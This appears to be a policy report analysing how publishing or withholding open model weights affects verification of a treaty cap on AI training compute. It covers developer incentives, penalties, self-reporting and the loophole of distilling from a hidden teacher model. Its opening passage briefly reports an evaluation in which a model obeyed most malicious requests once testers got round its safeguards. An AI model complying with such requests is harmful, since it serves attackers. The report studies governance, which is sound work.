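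The security case against Chinese models rests mostly on their behaviour. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get round its safeguards. The American models used for comparison complied with 8 per cent. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same evaluation, so openness was not the cause. The institute also worries that users cannot verify how a Chinese developer trained its model and might miss a planted weakness, though it knows of no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted one.

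The institute's remedy is for American laboratories to release more open-weight models. The laboratories want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and unauthorised distillation. In return, the institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Under a compute cap, this schedule would give foreign examiners a regular supply of American models and make a missed release easy to notice. A laboratory could still meet its obligation by releasing a model well below its best.

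Others fear that the government will restrict open models too much. Brookings published an argument that policies impeding domestic open-weight development would be the single greatest threat to American leadership in AI. Restricting Chinese weights would not necessarily impede domestic development, but it would take away the models that some American developers build on.

### Misuse, security and concealment

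A state may restrict open weights because foreigners could use them to cause harm, because it wants to keep valuable technology from rivals, or because the weights would reveal a breach of an agreement. Outsiders would see the same decision not to publish in each case, but the reasons would apply to different models.

| Motive | What the state would restrict | What it could still permit |
|---|---|---|
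| Preventing misuse | Models useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Release after developers remove the dangerous abilities |
| Protecting a strategic advantage | Leading models and methods, even harmless ones | API sales and older models |
| Concealing a breach | Models that point to undeclared compute, even weak ones | API sales and models that would pass examination |

Chinese officials have given the first motive for the October draft, and the draft's bans on malicious-code tools fit it well. ChinaTalk argues that the controls on frontier models and chip designs serve mainly to protect intellectual property. It adds that Xi does not separate the two aims, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

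Concealment is a poor explanation for the draft. China is not bound by a compute cap, and a state that wanted to hide weights would be unlikely to offer automatic licences for publishing them. The draft's parameter limit is also a poor guide to training compute. If Alibaba trained Qwen4-Max on as many tokens as Qwen3, training would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would exceed the parameter limit but reach only 15 per cent of the separate threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

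The draft could still make a verifier's work harder. It covers key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code and methods for optimising training. An examiner could use these to estimate how long a training run lasted, which is very hard to do from the final weights. A rule meant to protect trade secrets could therefore reduce the evidence available under a later treaty, even if nobody intended to conceal anything.

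A government that did want to hide a breach would probably cite misuse or national security. A verifier could test that explanation by asking to examine the model in private, inside the kind of secure hardware Scher and Thiergart propose. A state worried only about misuse should have little objection. But a state protecting its technology might refuse because it distrusts the hardware, so a refusal would be suspicious but would not prove a breach.

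### How a state bound by a compute cap might decide

Foreign users would probably care less about a breach than foreign governments. Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to more than 45 per cent in April 2026, according to the Manhattan Institute, despite the poor results in the American evaluation. Customers who accepted those security risks for a lower price seem unlikely to abandon a model because its developer used too much compute. The model would work as well as before, and they would already have a copy.

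A government could lose much more from exposure than the developer would. Other parties could impose sanctions, forbid their companies to host the model or start exceeding the cap themselves. A government that valued the cap because it restrained a rival could lose that restraint. It might therefore want to withhold a model that the developer would happily publish.

Stopping publication would also reduce foreign trust in China. Chinese developers gained from foreign anger when Washington cut off Anthropic's customers, and a Chinese ban on new releases would invite the same complaint. Shivam (2026) reported in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft controls alone raised doubts about future access for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen. The damage would be slower than from cutting off an API because existing copies would keep working,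 but developers who expected no successor would start looking for another family of models.

China could order its firms to stop publishing weights, as Webster says, but it might struggle to do so quietly. Reuters learned of the ministry's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai even though the talks had produced no order. In the United States, the AI Diffusion Rule excluded published weights because BIS judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks at the time. A later administration could judge differently, but a formal rule against publication would be public, and companies like Nvidia would probably oppose it.

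A government that already licensed releases could have each model examined before publication, approve those that looked compliant and delay the few that did not, so it would not need a general ban. It might delay a release even if the firm had broken the cap without the government's knowledge, to avoid a public accusation while it dealt with the firm privately. If the government already often refused releases on grounds of misuse, foreign observers would have little reason to notice one more refusal.

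## How a developer would weigh exposure against the gains from release

If its government leaves the decision to it, a developer has to compare what it would earn by publishing with what it could lose if examiners found a violation. Under a hypothetical treaty that capped training compute, the comparison would involve the following quantities:

- B is the extra profit from publishing the weights instead of offering the model only through an API.
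- V is the gain from breaking the cap, such as the extra revenue from a stronger model.
- F is the penalty for a violation that comes to light, including sanctions and lost business as well as fines.
- p_open and p_api are the developer's estimates of the chance of discovery if it publishes the weights and if it keeps them behind an API.

A developer that complies and publishes gains B. One that violates and publishes gains V + B but faces an expected penalty of p_open × F. One that violates and withholds gains only V and faces an expected penalty of p_api × F. A developer could also comply and withhold, but this would benefit it only if publishing lost it money.

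### An illustration

Suppose B is $300 million, F is $2 billion and p_api is 10 per cent. If nobody could analyse weights, publishing them would not make discovery more likely, so p_open would also be 10 per cent. Suppose forensic analysis raises p_open to 30 per cent. These figures are hypothetical, and existing methods could not achieve an increase of 20 percentage points for a sparse model near a high compute threshold. The table shows the payoffs in millions of dollars for two developers, one that would gain $250 million from violating and one that would gain $600 million.

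| Choice | V = 250, no forensics | V = 250, forensics | V = 600, no forensics | V = 600, forensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply and publish | 300 | **300** | 300 | 300 |
| Violate and publish | **350** | −50 | **700** | 300 |
| Violate and withhold | 50 | 50 | 400 | **400** |

Without forensic analysis, both developers break the cap and publish their weights. With it, the developer that stood to gain $250 million complies and still publishes, which is what the verifier wants. The developer that stood to gain $600 million still breaks the cap but now keeps its weights private, so the verifier gets neither compliance nor evidence.

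The same comparison gives two general conditions. A developer that has decided to violate will withhold its weights if

(p_open − p_api) × F > B

The left side is the extra chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty (F). Here it is $400 million, more than the $300 million gain from publishing (B). A violator would publish only if the extra chance fell below 15 percentage points (B divided by F). If the penalty were smaller than B, even certain discovery would not make a violator withhold. For example, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be far too small to change this developer's decision.

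A developer will comply if V is less than both of the following:

p_open × F and B + p_api × F

The first amount is the expected penalty for violating openly. The second is what the developer gives up by violating in secret, namely the profit from publishing plus the smaller expected penalty. With the figures above, these conditions divide developers into three groups:

| Gain from violating | Without forensics | With forensics |
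|---|---|---|
| Below $200 million | Comply and publish | Comply and publish |
| $200–500 million | Violate and publish | Comply and publish |
| Above $500 million | Violate and publish | Violate and withhold |

### Why better forensics may not help

In this example, forensic analysis cannot deter a developer that stands to gain more than $500 million, however accurate the analysis becomes, because the developer can always withhold the weights. Once p_open reaches 25 per cent, further gains in accuracy only give violators a stronger reason to withhold their weights.

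A better method can even make a violation harder to find, because it can lead a developer to withhold the weights. If p_open were 20 per cent, the developer that stood to gain $600 million would violate and publish, with a payoff of $500 million and a 20 per cent chance of being found out. If p_open were 30 per cent, it would still violate but withhold the weights, and the chance would drop to 10 per cent. The better method would, however, deter developers that stood to gain between $400 million and $500 million. Whether it was worth having would depend on how many developers were in that range and how many were above it.

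Inspections and whistleblowers don't have this drawback, because they also work when a model is available only through an API. Increasing p_api from 10 to 15 per cent would raise the limit of deterrence from $500 million to $600 million.

The profit from publishing, B, matters just as much. For a developer like Mistral, which sells customers control over their own systems, B might be $500 million. It would break the cap only if it stood to gain more than $600 million from doing so, and it would still publish. For a developer like Alibaba, which has moved its flagship between open and closed release, B might be only $50 million. Forensic analysis would then raise the gain needed to make breaking the cap worthwhile from $200 million to only $250 million, and a violator would withhold its model if publishing raised the chance of discovery by just 2.5 percentage points.

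The calculation assumes that the developer knows about the forensic method before it trains the model. If the method appears after training, the developer has already broken the cap and can only decide whether to publish. The developer that stood to gain $250 million would then withhold the model, because withholding would leave it with $50 million and publishing would carry an expected loss of $50 million. A verifier that wants compliance should therefore announce its detection capabilities before developers start training. If it mainly wants to catch past violators, it should say as little as possible until they have published.

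Publication is also permanent, so p_open has to account for methods that researchers have yet to invent. If examiners had a 5 per cent chance each year of exposing a published model, the chance over ten years would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A developer can retire an API-only model after a year or two, although company records and former staff may still expose the model. However, a company worried about surviving the next two years may not care much about a penalty ten years away.

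### False accusations

Mistaken findings can deter compliant developers too. Suppose that publishing brings a 5 per cent chance of a false finding that leads to the full $2 billion penalty, and that an API-only model carries no such risk. The expected cost of publishing is then $100 million. A developer with a B of $300 million would still publish, but one with a B of $80 million would withhold a legal model.

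False findings also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose a developer would gain $450 million by breaking the cap. If examiners never made mistakes, it would earn $300 million by complying and publishing the weights and $250 million by breaking the cap and withholding them, so it would comply. A 5 per cent risk of a false finding reduces the value of complying and publishing to $200 million, so the developer would do better to break the cap and withhold the weights.

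A developer with good training records could probably clear itself for much less than $2 billion. If an investigation cost it $100 million in lawyers, delays and lost contracts, a 5 per cent risk of one would cost $5 million on average, which is unlikely to change its decision. But the verifier would have to accept the records, and the developer would have to be willing to show them. A developer that regards its data mix as its main advantage might give up a moderately profitable release rather than disclose it. It might also train well below the cap to leave a margin for error, which would produce a weaker model than the law allows.

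### Whether silence looks like guilt

Withholding weights has not aroused any suspicion so far. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed why it might. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains their argument, which economists call unravelling. The firm with the best news reveals it. Its audience then infers that the silent firms have worse news, so the firm with the second-best news reveals its own, and so on until every firm has disclosed.

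Suppose five developers used 20, 40, 60, 80 and 120 per cent of the compute that a treaty allows, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all of them kept quiet, outsiders who knew the five figures but not whose they were would assume that each had used the average, 64 per cent. The developer at 20 per cent would therefore disclose to look better. That would raise the average for the rest to 75 per cent, so the developer at 40 would disclose too. The developers at 60 and 80 would follow for the same reason, as the average for those still silent rose to 87 and then 100 per cent. Only the developer at 120 would remain silent, and outsiders could infer that it had broken the treaty.

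The argument requires that disclosure cost the developer nothing and prove its compliance, and publishing weights usually meets neither condition. Even a compliant developer may have a good reason not to publish, because it may lose revenue. The weights of a sparse model are also often consistent with training runs both above and below a cap, so publishing them would not clear the developer. A developer that expects inspectors to clear it anyway has less need to prove its innocence by publishing.

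The article in CLS Blue Sky Blog covers another exception, in which a firm is unsure what its audience wants. Training compute could easily be such a case, since a very large run might look like a sign of strength to investors and a sign of a breach to a verifier.

How suspicious a verifier should be of a withheld model depends on how many compliant developers also withhold. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers break a cap and that all 100 keep their weights private. If 40 per cent of the 900 compliant developers also withhold, there are 360 innocent withheld models and 100 guilty ones:

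100 / (100 + 360) ≈ 22%

If only 5 per cent of the compliant developers withhold, there are 45 innocent withheld models:

100 / (100 + 45) ≈ 69%

Before knowing who had published, the verifier would put the chance that any given developer was a violator at 10 per cent. If every violator and 40 per cent of compliant developers withheld their models, about 22 per cent of withheld models would come from violators. If half the violators published instead, the figure would fall to about 12 per cent. Withholding therefore raises suspicion in both cases, but even 22 per cent is a poor basis for sanctions.

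A verifier could still consider whether a developer withheld its weights when choosing whom to inspect. Inspecting developers at random would take an average of ten visits to find each violator. Inspecting only those that withheld would take between four and five if many compliant developers withhold, and fewer than two if hardly any do.

Extra inspections of this kind would also change the original calculation. Suppose they raised the chance of discovery for a withheld model from 10 to 20 per cent, while p_open stayed at 30 per cent. The extra expected penalty for publishing would fall to $200 million, less than the $300 million that publication earns, so violators would have no reason to hide their weights. Developers would comply unless they stood to gain more than $600 million from a violation. The inspections would also burden compliant firms that keep their weights private for ordinary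 commercial reasons.

Examining weights and training records confidentially would reduce this burden, because compliant developers could clear themselves without publishing.

### Paying developers to be open, or charging them for secrecy

Governments can also influence B directly by making secrecy more burdensome. The EU does this in a small way by exempting some open-source models from documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers might respond to such rules.

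Their economic model has two companies. A "generalist" has built a general-purpose AI model with performance α₀, and a "specialist" may fine-tune it to a higher performance, α₁. A regulator first announces how open the AI model must be to avoid a penalty. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue, the generalist chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it.

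Openness, ω, runs from 0 for a model that the generalist does not release to 1 for one with every component public and no restrictions on use. The generalist's payoff is:

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − R

The first term is the generalist's income, where δ is its share of the revenue from a closed model and ε is the value of the reputation it gains from an open one. The second is the cost of documenting and releasing the model safely, which rises with openness. The third is the cost of hosting, which falls with openness because users run the model themselves. R is the regulatory penalty, which the generalist pays only if ω is below the regulator's threshold, θ.

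The specialist gets the rest of the revenue but pays for fine-tuning and its share of the hosting. Fine-tuning costs (α₁ − α₀)²/ω, so it becomes prohibitively expensive when the model is nearly closed.

Without regulation, a generalist with a strong model usually closes it, since it can sell access without the specialist's improvements. One with a weaker model and little reputation to gain chooses partial openness, because it needs the specialist to make the product worth buying. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Google's practice of keeping its best models closed and releasing weaker open ones. Their data on actual releases are less convincing, because the researchers label Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 72B as closed although anyone can download the weights of both.

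The effect of regulation depends on the penalty and the openness threshold. If the penalty is too small relative to the threshold, the generalist pays it and stays closed, which leaves both companies worse off without making the model more open. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the generalist withdraws from the market. Between these extremes, it opens its model just enough to meet the threshold. When the model is strong, this mainly transfers income from the generalist to the specialist.

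Both companies can gain from regulation when the model is weak. In one example, where α₀ is 0.1, the generalist chooses almost no openness without regulation, and each company earns about 0.048. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the generalist opens its model to 0.6, fine-tuning raises performance to 0.27, and the payoffs rise to 0.058 for the generalist and 0.109 for the specialist. The generalist's share of closed revenue also rises from 53 to 97 per cent, probably because the penalty makes its promise of openness credible. Without the penalty, a generalist that had secured such a large share would do better to keep the model closed.

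The preprint also gives a formula for the smallest penalty that would make the generalist meet the threshold:

R = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

This formula correctly suggests that stricter thresholds need larger penalties, but its numbers are unreliable. The proof uses the same final performance for open and closed models, even though the specialist can improve only an open one. In the example above, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 0.2, but a penalty of 0.05 was enough.

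Qiu and colleagues' model does not include violations or the chance of discovery, and it assumes the regulator can see exactly how open each AI model is. It has only one generalist, and they acknowledge leaving out competition between developers and the safety risks of open models.

Two of its ideas are still useful for thinking about a compute cap. One is that stronger models are less profitable to publish. The illustration assumed that B was the same for compliant and violating models, but extra compute should produce a better model, and customers would pay more for it through an API. If B fell to $100 million for the violating model, a 5-point increase in the chance of discovery would be enough to make the developer withhold it. If B fell below zero, the developer would withhold it regardless of forensic analysis.

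A charge for withholding weights could also offset the fear of exposure. In the original illustration, the extra expected penalty for publishing exceeds B by $100 million. If withholding weights cost every developer slightly more than that, violators would publish again, and developers would comply unless they stood to gain more than $600 million. The EU's exemption could not have this effect, because it does not apply to models above the compute threshold and probably saves developers far less than $100 million.

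### Avoidance and the size of the penalty

A developer that withholds its weights to escape examination is practising what economists call avoidance, which means using resources to lower the chance of being caught. In doing so, it gives up B, the gains from release. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) complains that theorists of law enforcement closely study how the state detects offences but largely ignore how offenders hide them.

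The standard argument, dating back to the economist Gary Becker, is that fines should be as high as possible because the state can then spend less on detection. A 10 per cent chance of a $2 billion fine carries the same expected penalty as a 20 per cent chance of a $1 billion fine, but the lower chance requires less detection. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) showed that the highest possible fine is not always best when offenders can pay to avoid capture, because higher fines can lead them to spend more on hiding.

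The developer that stands to gain $600 million shows how this could happen under a compute cap. With forensic analysis in use, its payoffs in millions of dollars change with the penalty as follows:

| Penalty | Comply and publish | Violate and publish | Violate and withhold | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 300 | **600** | 500 | 30% |
| $2 billion | 300 | 300 | **400** | 10% |
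| $4 billion | **300** | −300 | 200 | No violation |

Doubling the penalty from $1 billion to $2 billion makes the developer hide rather than comply, and its expected penalty falls from $300 million to $200 million. Only a penalty above $3 billion would make it comply. A verifier that could not credibly threaten that much might learn more by setting a smaller penalty, because violators would still publish.

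Later economists have found conditions under which very high fines make sense again. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes one argument, that a state with higher fines can monitor less, which makes hiding less useful. In the illustration, a $4 billion penalty combined with a weak forensic method that raised p_open only to 15 per cent would deter developers from violations worth up to $600 million. Publishing would add $200 million to the expected penalty, too little to give violators a reason to withhold their weights. The $2 billion penalty with the stronger method deterred only violations worth up to $500 million, and it led the remaining violators to withhold.

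Langlais's *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence* extends Malik's analysis and finds that the maximum fine is always efficient if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. A developer that multiplied the chance by the penalty would respond equally to both. Real executives might respond differently, but nobody has tested this for decisions about publishing weights.

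Penalties are also limited in practice. A company cannot pay a fine larger than what it has, and the United States reportedly held off blacklisting DeepSeek for diplomatic reasons. A developer that doubts governments would impose a $4 billion penalty will use a lower figure in its calculation.

Fining developers that refuse an examination may not solve the problem either. A determined violator might use the model only inside the company, so the verifier would lose even the evidence an API provides.

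### Rewarding developers that confess

A verifier could instead give violators a reason to report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard theory of enforcement. They found that it saves resources, because the authority does not have to detect people who report themselves, and that it reduces risk, because those people face a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one.

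The penalty for confessing has to be slightly lower than what the violator expects to lose by hiding. In the illustration, a violator that withholds its weights faces an expected penalty of $200 million and gives up $300 million in profit from publishing. If it could confess and then publish legally, it would prefer that to hiding as long as the penalty for confessing was below $500 million.

Suppose the treaty set the penalty for confessing at $499 million. A developer that stood to gain $600 million would break the cap, confess and publish, because its payoff would be $401 million, compared with $400 million for hiding. A developer that stood to gain $450 million would still comply. Deterrence would therefore be almost as strong as before, but the verifier would learn about every violation and outsiders could examine the models.

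This works much less well if a developer that confesses must destroy the model, which a treaty meant to keep dangerous models from existing might well require. The developer would then lose its gain from the violation as well as paying the penalty, so it would rather hide the violation and risk being caught. Letting it publish the weights could be even worse if the model was dangerous. A compromise would let it keep selling access under supervision, without publishing the weights. It would then confess only if the penalty was below $200 million, since it would no longer recover the profit from publishing.

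Self-reporting would be most useful just after a new forensic method appeared. Some developers would already have broken the cap, assuming nobody could tell, and the new method would give them a reason to withhold models they had planned to publish. A temporary offer of lower penalties could persuade some of them to report themselves. They would have to trust the verifier to keep its promise, and their own governments might still press them to stay silent to avoid an international dispute.

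## API-only service, secrecy and smaller distilled releases

A developer that decides not to publish a model's weights can sell access through an API, keep the model for internal use, or publish a smaller model distilled from it. How much evidence a verifier loses depends on that choice.

| Alternative | Evidence lost | Evidence left | What the developer gives up | Rule that could restore the evidence |
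|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only service | Parameter counts, direct comparison of weights | Outputs, training records, customers | Self-hosting users and wider adoption | Duty to keep training records and show them to inspectors |
| Full secrecy | The weights and outputs | Chips, power use, staff | All outside revenue from the model | Duty to declare large training runs |
| Distilled release | The teacher's weights, and its outputs if nobody outside can use it | The student's weights | Open release of the strongest model | Duty to disclose the teacher and its training compute |

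### Selling access through an API

A regulator with inspection powers loses fairly little when a developer keeps its weights behind an API. It can still demand training records, which should show the numbers of training tokens and active parameters.

The EU's AI Act treats API access as one way of placing a model on the market, alongside downloads and physical copies. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute must report the amount to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at the number. If the developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as a systemic risk and fine the developer. Companies that build products on the model can also file complaints.

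The Commission accepts two methods of calculating training compute. One is the 6ND rule, for some large dense models. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. A regulator could compare the results of the two methods, especially if a separate company ran the data centre and kept its own logs.

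The results can be far apart, as one of the Commission's worked examples suggests. For an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP from 370,000 hours of H100 use. Under the 6ND rule, that compute would correspond to about 108 trillion training tokens, three times what Alibaba reported for Qwen3. The chips may have run far below the 50 per cent utilisation the Commission assumed, or spent some of the time on other work, such as running a teacher model. A gap of this size would give an inspector something specific to ask the developer about, but it would not prove that the developer had broken a rule.

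Even honest records can leave it unclear whether a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission asks for estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side. This matters little when crossing the threshold only brings extra duties, but a treaty that banned training above a limit would need a narrower margin of error or a rule for how to treat uncertain cases.

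When a developer withholds a model's weights, a foreign verifier loses much more than a domestic regulator. The European Commission can demand records from a Chinese developer that sells API access in the EU, but not from one that serves only customers in China. A treaty would have to give foreign inspectors the right to see training records.

The developer can also replace or delete an API-only model, so a verifier that becomes suspicious two years later may find nothing to examine. A treaty could require developers to keep the weights and training logs for several years, or to deposit a sealed copy with the verifier. New York's RAISE Act offers a modest precedent, since it requires developers that redact parts of their published safety documents to keep the full text for five years.

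### Keeping a model secret

If a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, outsiders can no longer test it, see its price or hear from its customers, and they may not know it exists.

A developer that keeps its model fully secret gives up the profits from selling access. In the illustration from the previous section, a violator that sold access through an API faced a 10 per cent chance of a $2 billion penalty. If full secrecy cut that chance to 5 per cent, the expected penalty would fall by $100 million, so the developer would stop selling access only if the sales added less than $100 million to its profits. A company with a leading model would probably lose far more than that.

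Secrecy makes more sense for a government that wants a model for military or intelligence work and doesn't need customers. A company might also benefit a good deal from a model it never sells, by using it for programming, research or generating training data for other models.

The remaining evidence comes from chips, power use and people. Rahman argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that developers cannot hide data centres large enough for frontier training. But a satellite image does not show what the chips inside are doing. A company with a large, well-known cluster could train an undeclared model on it between other jobs, and investigators could find out only from its logs or staff.

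Rahman's simulations also suggest that a developer could spread training across many small sites, though this would get much more expensive for larger runs. The hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the cost of using a single cluster, and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. This kind of secrecy is therefore a more serious problem for a limit near the EU's threshold than for one near California's. Besides chip tracking and whistleblowing, Rahman recommends forensic accounting and requiring owners to register clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

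Under the EU AI Act, a developer that never meant to sell a model could argue that it had nothing to report. The Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before the main run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. But this duty falls on "providers", and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing the model on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

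New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will cover secret models more directly when it takes effect in January 2027. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They also may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York without filing a disclosure statement.

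A verifier would learn little about compute from the disclosure statement. The law requires the developer to list its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models or training runs. The state office in charge can ask for more. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### Publishing a student and hiding its teacher

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes a developer that trains a teacher model above a compute threshold but never puts it on the market. It then distils the teacher into a student that takes much less compute to train, and sells or publishes the student. If the law counts only the student's own training compute, the developer avoids the duties that the threshold was meant to impose. Pistillo and Villalobos add that whether this works depends heavily on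 how thoroughly regulators check compute reports and whether they look for models that developers have not deployed externally.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation could reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by up to a factor of ten. The evidence for this figure is thin. The figure partly reflects how much smaller student models are than their teachers, as with TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT. But a smaller model may not take proportionally less compute to train, and it may not match its teacher's performance. In a direct comparison of performance and training compute, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

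Even a 2.5-fold saving in training compute would be enough to confuse an examiner, because Moonshot claims that K3's design is 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. An examiner who found that a published model was unusually capable for its training compute could not tell whether the developer had a hidden teacher or a better design. Lineage tests would not settle the question, because they compare two models and the examiner would have only the published one.

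Releasing a smaller distilled model is the most worrying of the three alternatives because the company gives up little. As Alibaba has shown, a company can keep its flagship closed and still attract developers with smaller open models.

The illustration from the previous section shows how much this could weaken deterrence. There, publishing a model was worth $300 million, and forensic analysis deterred violations worth up to $500 million. Now suppose that a violator keeps its strongest model behind an API and earns $200 million by publishing a compliant student. Withholding the strongest model then costs it only $100 million in lost publishing profit, plus the expected penalty of $200 million:

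(300 − 200) + 10% × 2,000 = $300 million

A developer that stood to gain more than $300 million would therefore break the cap. Without forensic analysis, that threshold would have been $200 million, so the student removes two-thirds of the deterrence that the analysis adds. If the student earned as much as an open release of the strongest model, the analysis would add no deterrence.

A government could benefit in the same way. Foreign companies and public agencies would keep building on its firms' models, and the government could cite a clean examination of the student model as evidence that it was complying with the treaty, while using the teacher model for its own purposes.

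Developers distil models for ordinary reasons, mainly because small models are cheaper to run and more people have the hardware for them, so not every small open model is a sign of a hidden violation. Moonshot used nine teacher models to make K3 and the technical details became public, so distillation need not involve concealment.

### How the rules count a teacher's compute

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a distilled model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must count the compute the teacher model used to generate that data. This includes data the developer discards, so if the teacher generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher.

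A hypothetical teacher model has 200 billion active parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its student has 30 billion active parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of them generated by the teacher. Generating text takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token.

| What the rule counts | Addition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
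| Also the teacher's text generation (Commission guidelines) | 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Also the teacher's training (*Practical Principles*) | 6 × 200 billion × 40 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The student's training compute is well below the EU threshold by the Commission's method, but five times the threshold if the teacher's training counts. Discarded text could also add substantially to the total. If the developer kept only a tenth of the text the teacher generated, generating all of it would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the student's total would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold.

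The exclusion does little harm when a developer also sells the teacher in the EU, because the developer already has duties for that model. But if the developer never puts the teacher on the EU market, its training may not count anywhere.

The Commission also excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text. A developer could therefore lower its official compute total by publishing the text the teacher model generated. This would at least help examiners, who could count the published tokens and study the text the student model learned from.

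Lawyers read the guidelines differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) takes them to mean that a distilled version inherits the original model's compute. The guidelines do say that distillation makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model. But their list of exclusions specifically mentions the training of parent models used in distillation, which seems the better guide to how the Commission would count compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports newer guidance on general-purpose models, so the details may have changed since July 2025.

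*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes a stricter approach that counts all the compute a developer uses in a project, including compute for teacher models, dataset creation and abandoned versions. Its main example is DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. This figure left out the cost of R1, the model DeepSeek used as a teacher.

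The same proposal exempts open models and data that a developer gets free from others, partly because nobody may know how much compute went into them. This could create another loophole, since a developer might publish a half-finished model and treat it as a free resource. The proposal therefore suggests still counting anything the same developer openly released in, say, the six months before the new project began. Developers would have to justify their exclusions in an itemised report that regulators could audit.

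Pistillo and Villalobos, who wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, suggest two ways to close the distillation loophole. One is for a regulator to impose the usual duties on a student model whenever its teacher model was above the threshold. This would tie the duties to the source of the student's abilities, but the regulator would have to know about the teacher.

Alternatively, the law could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which in the EU would be 10²⁴ FLOP. This would make published weights useful again. A student model with 30 billion active parameters would cross the lower threshold after about 5.6 trillion training tokens, far fewer than developers now typically use, so an examiner could be fairly confident that it was covered without seeing the teacher. But someone would still have to show that the developer had used distillation. The lower threshold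 would also burden smaller developers that had distilled another company's model and had no hidden teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden on regulators would be manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of 2024, though they warned that cheap distillation could increase the number.

New York briefly adopted a version of these ideas. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill that legislators passed in 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier in this report, $5 million would buy about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 4 per cent of the main threshold of 10²⁶.

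The final law omits the clause. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, according to Gluck (2026) in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. She signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention distillation. The law will therefore probably impose no duties for a student model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The student's developer will still be covered if it trained a teacher model above that threshold, even if it never releases the teacher.

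These counting rules matter most for laws that impose duties on a released model. If a treaty banned training above a compute limit, training a teacher above that limit would violate it however much of the teacher's compute counted towards the student, and the verifier would have to find the teacher.

### Attaching duties to training

The most general remedy is to regulate the training run, whatever the developer later does with the model. A treaty could require developers to give notice before any large run, record the chips and tokens used during it, and give inspectors access afterwards. It could also require them to disclose which models generated a new model's private training data. If this disclosure duty applied to API-only models as well as open ones, it would not give developers another reason to avoid releasing weights.

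Such duties would greatly reduce the advantage of withholding a declared model, because inspectors could examine its records anyway. If developers also had to deposit their teacher models, a verifier could compare each student model with the teacher its developer named.

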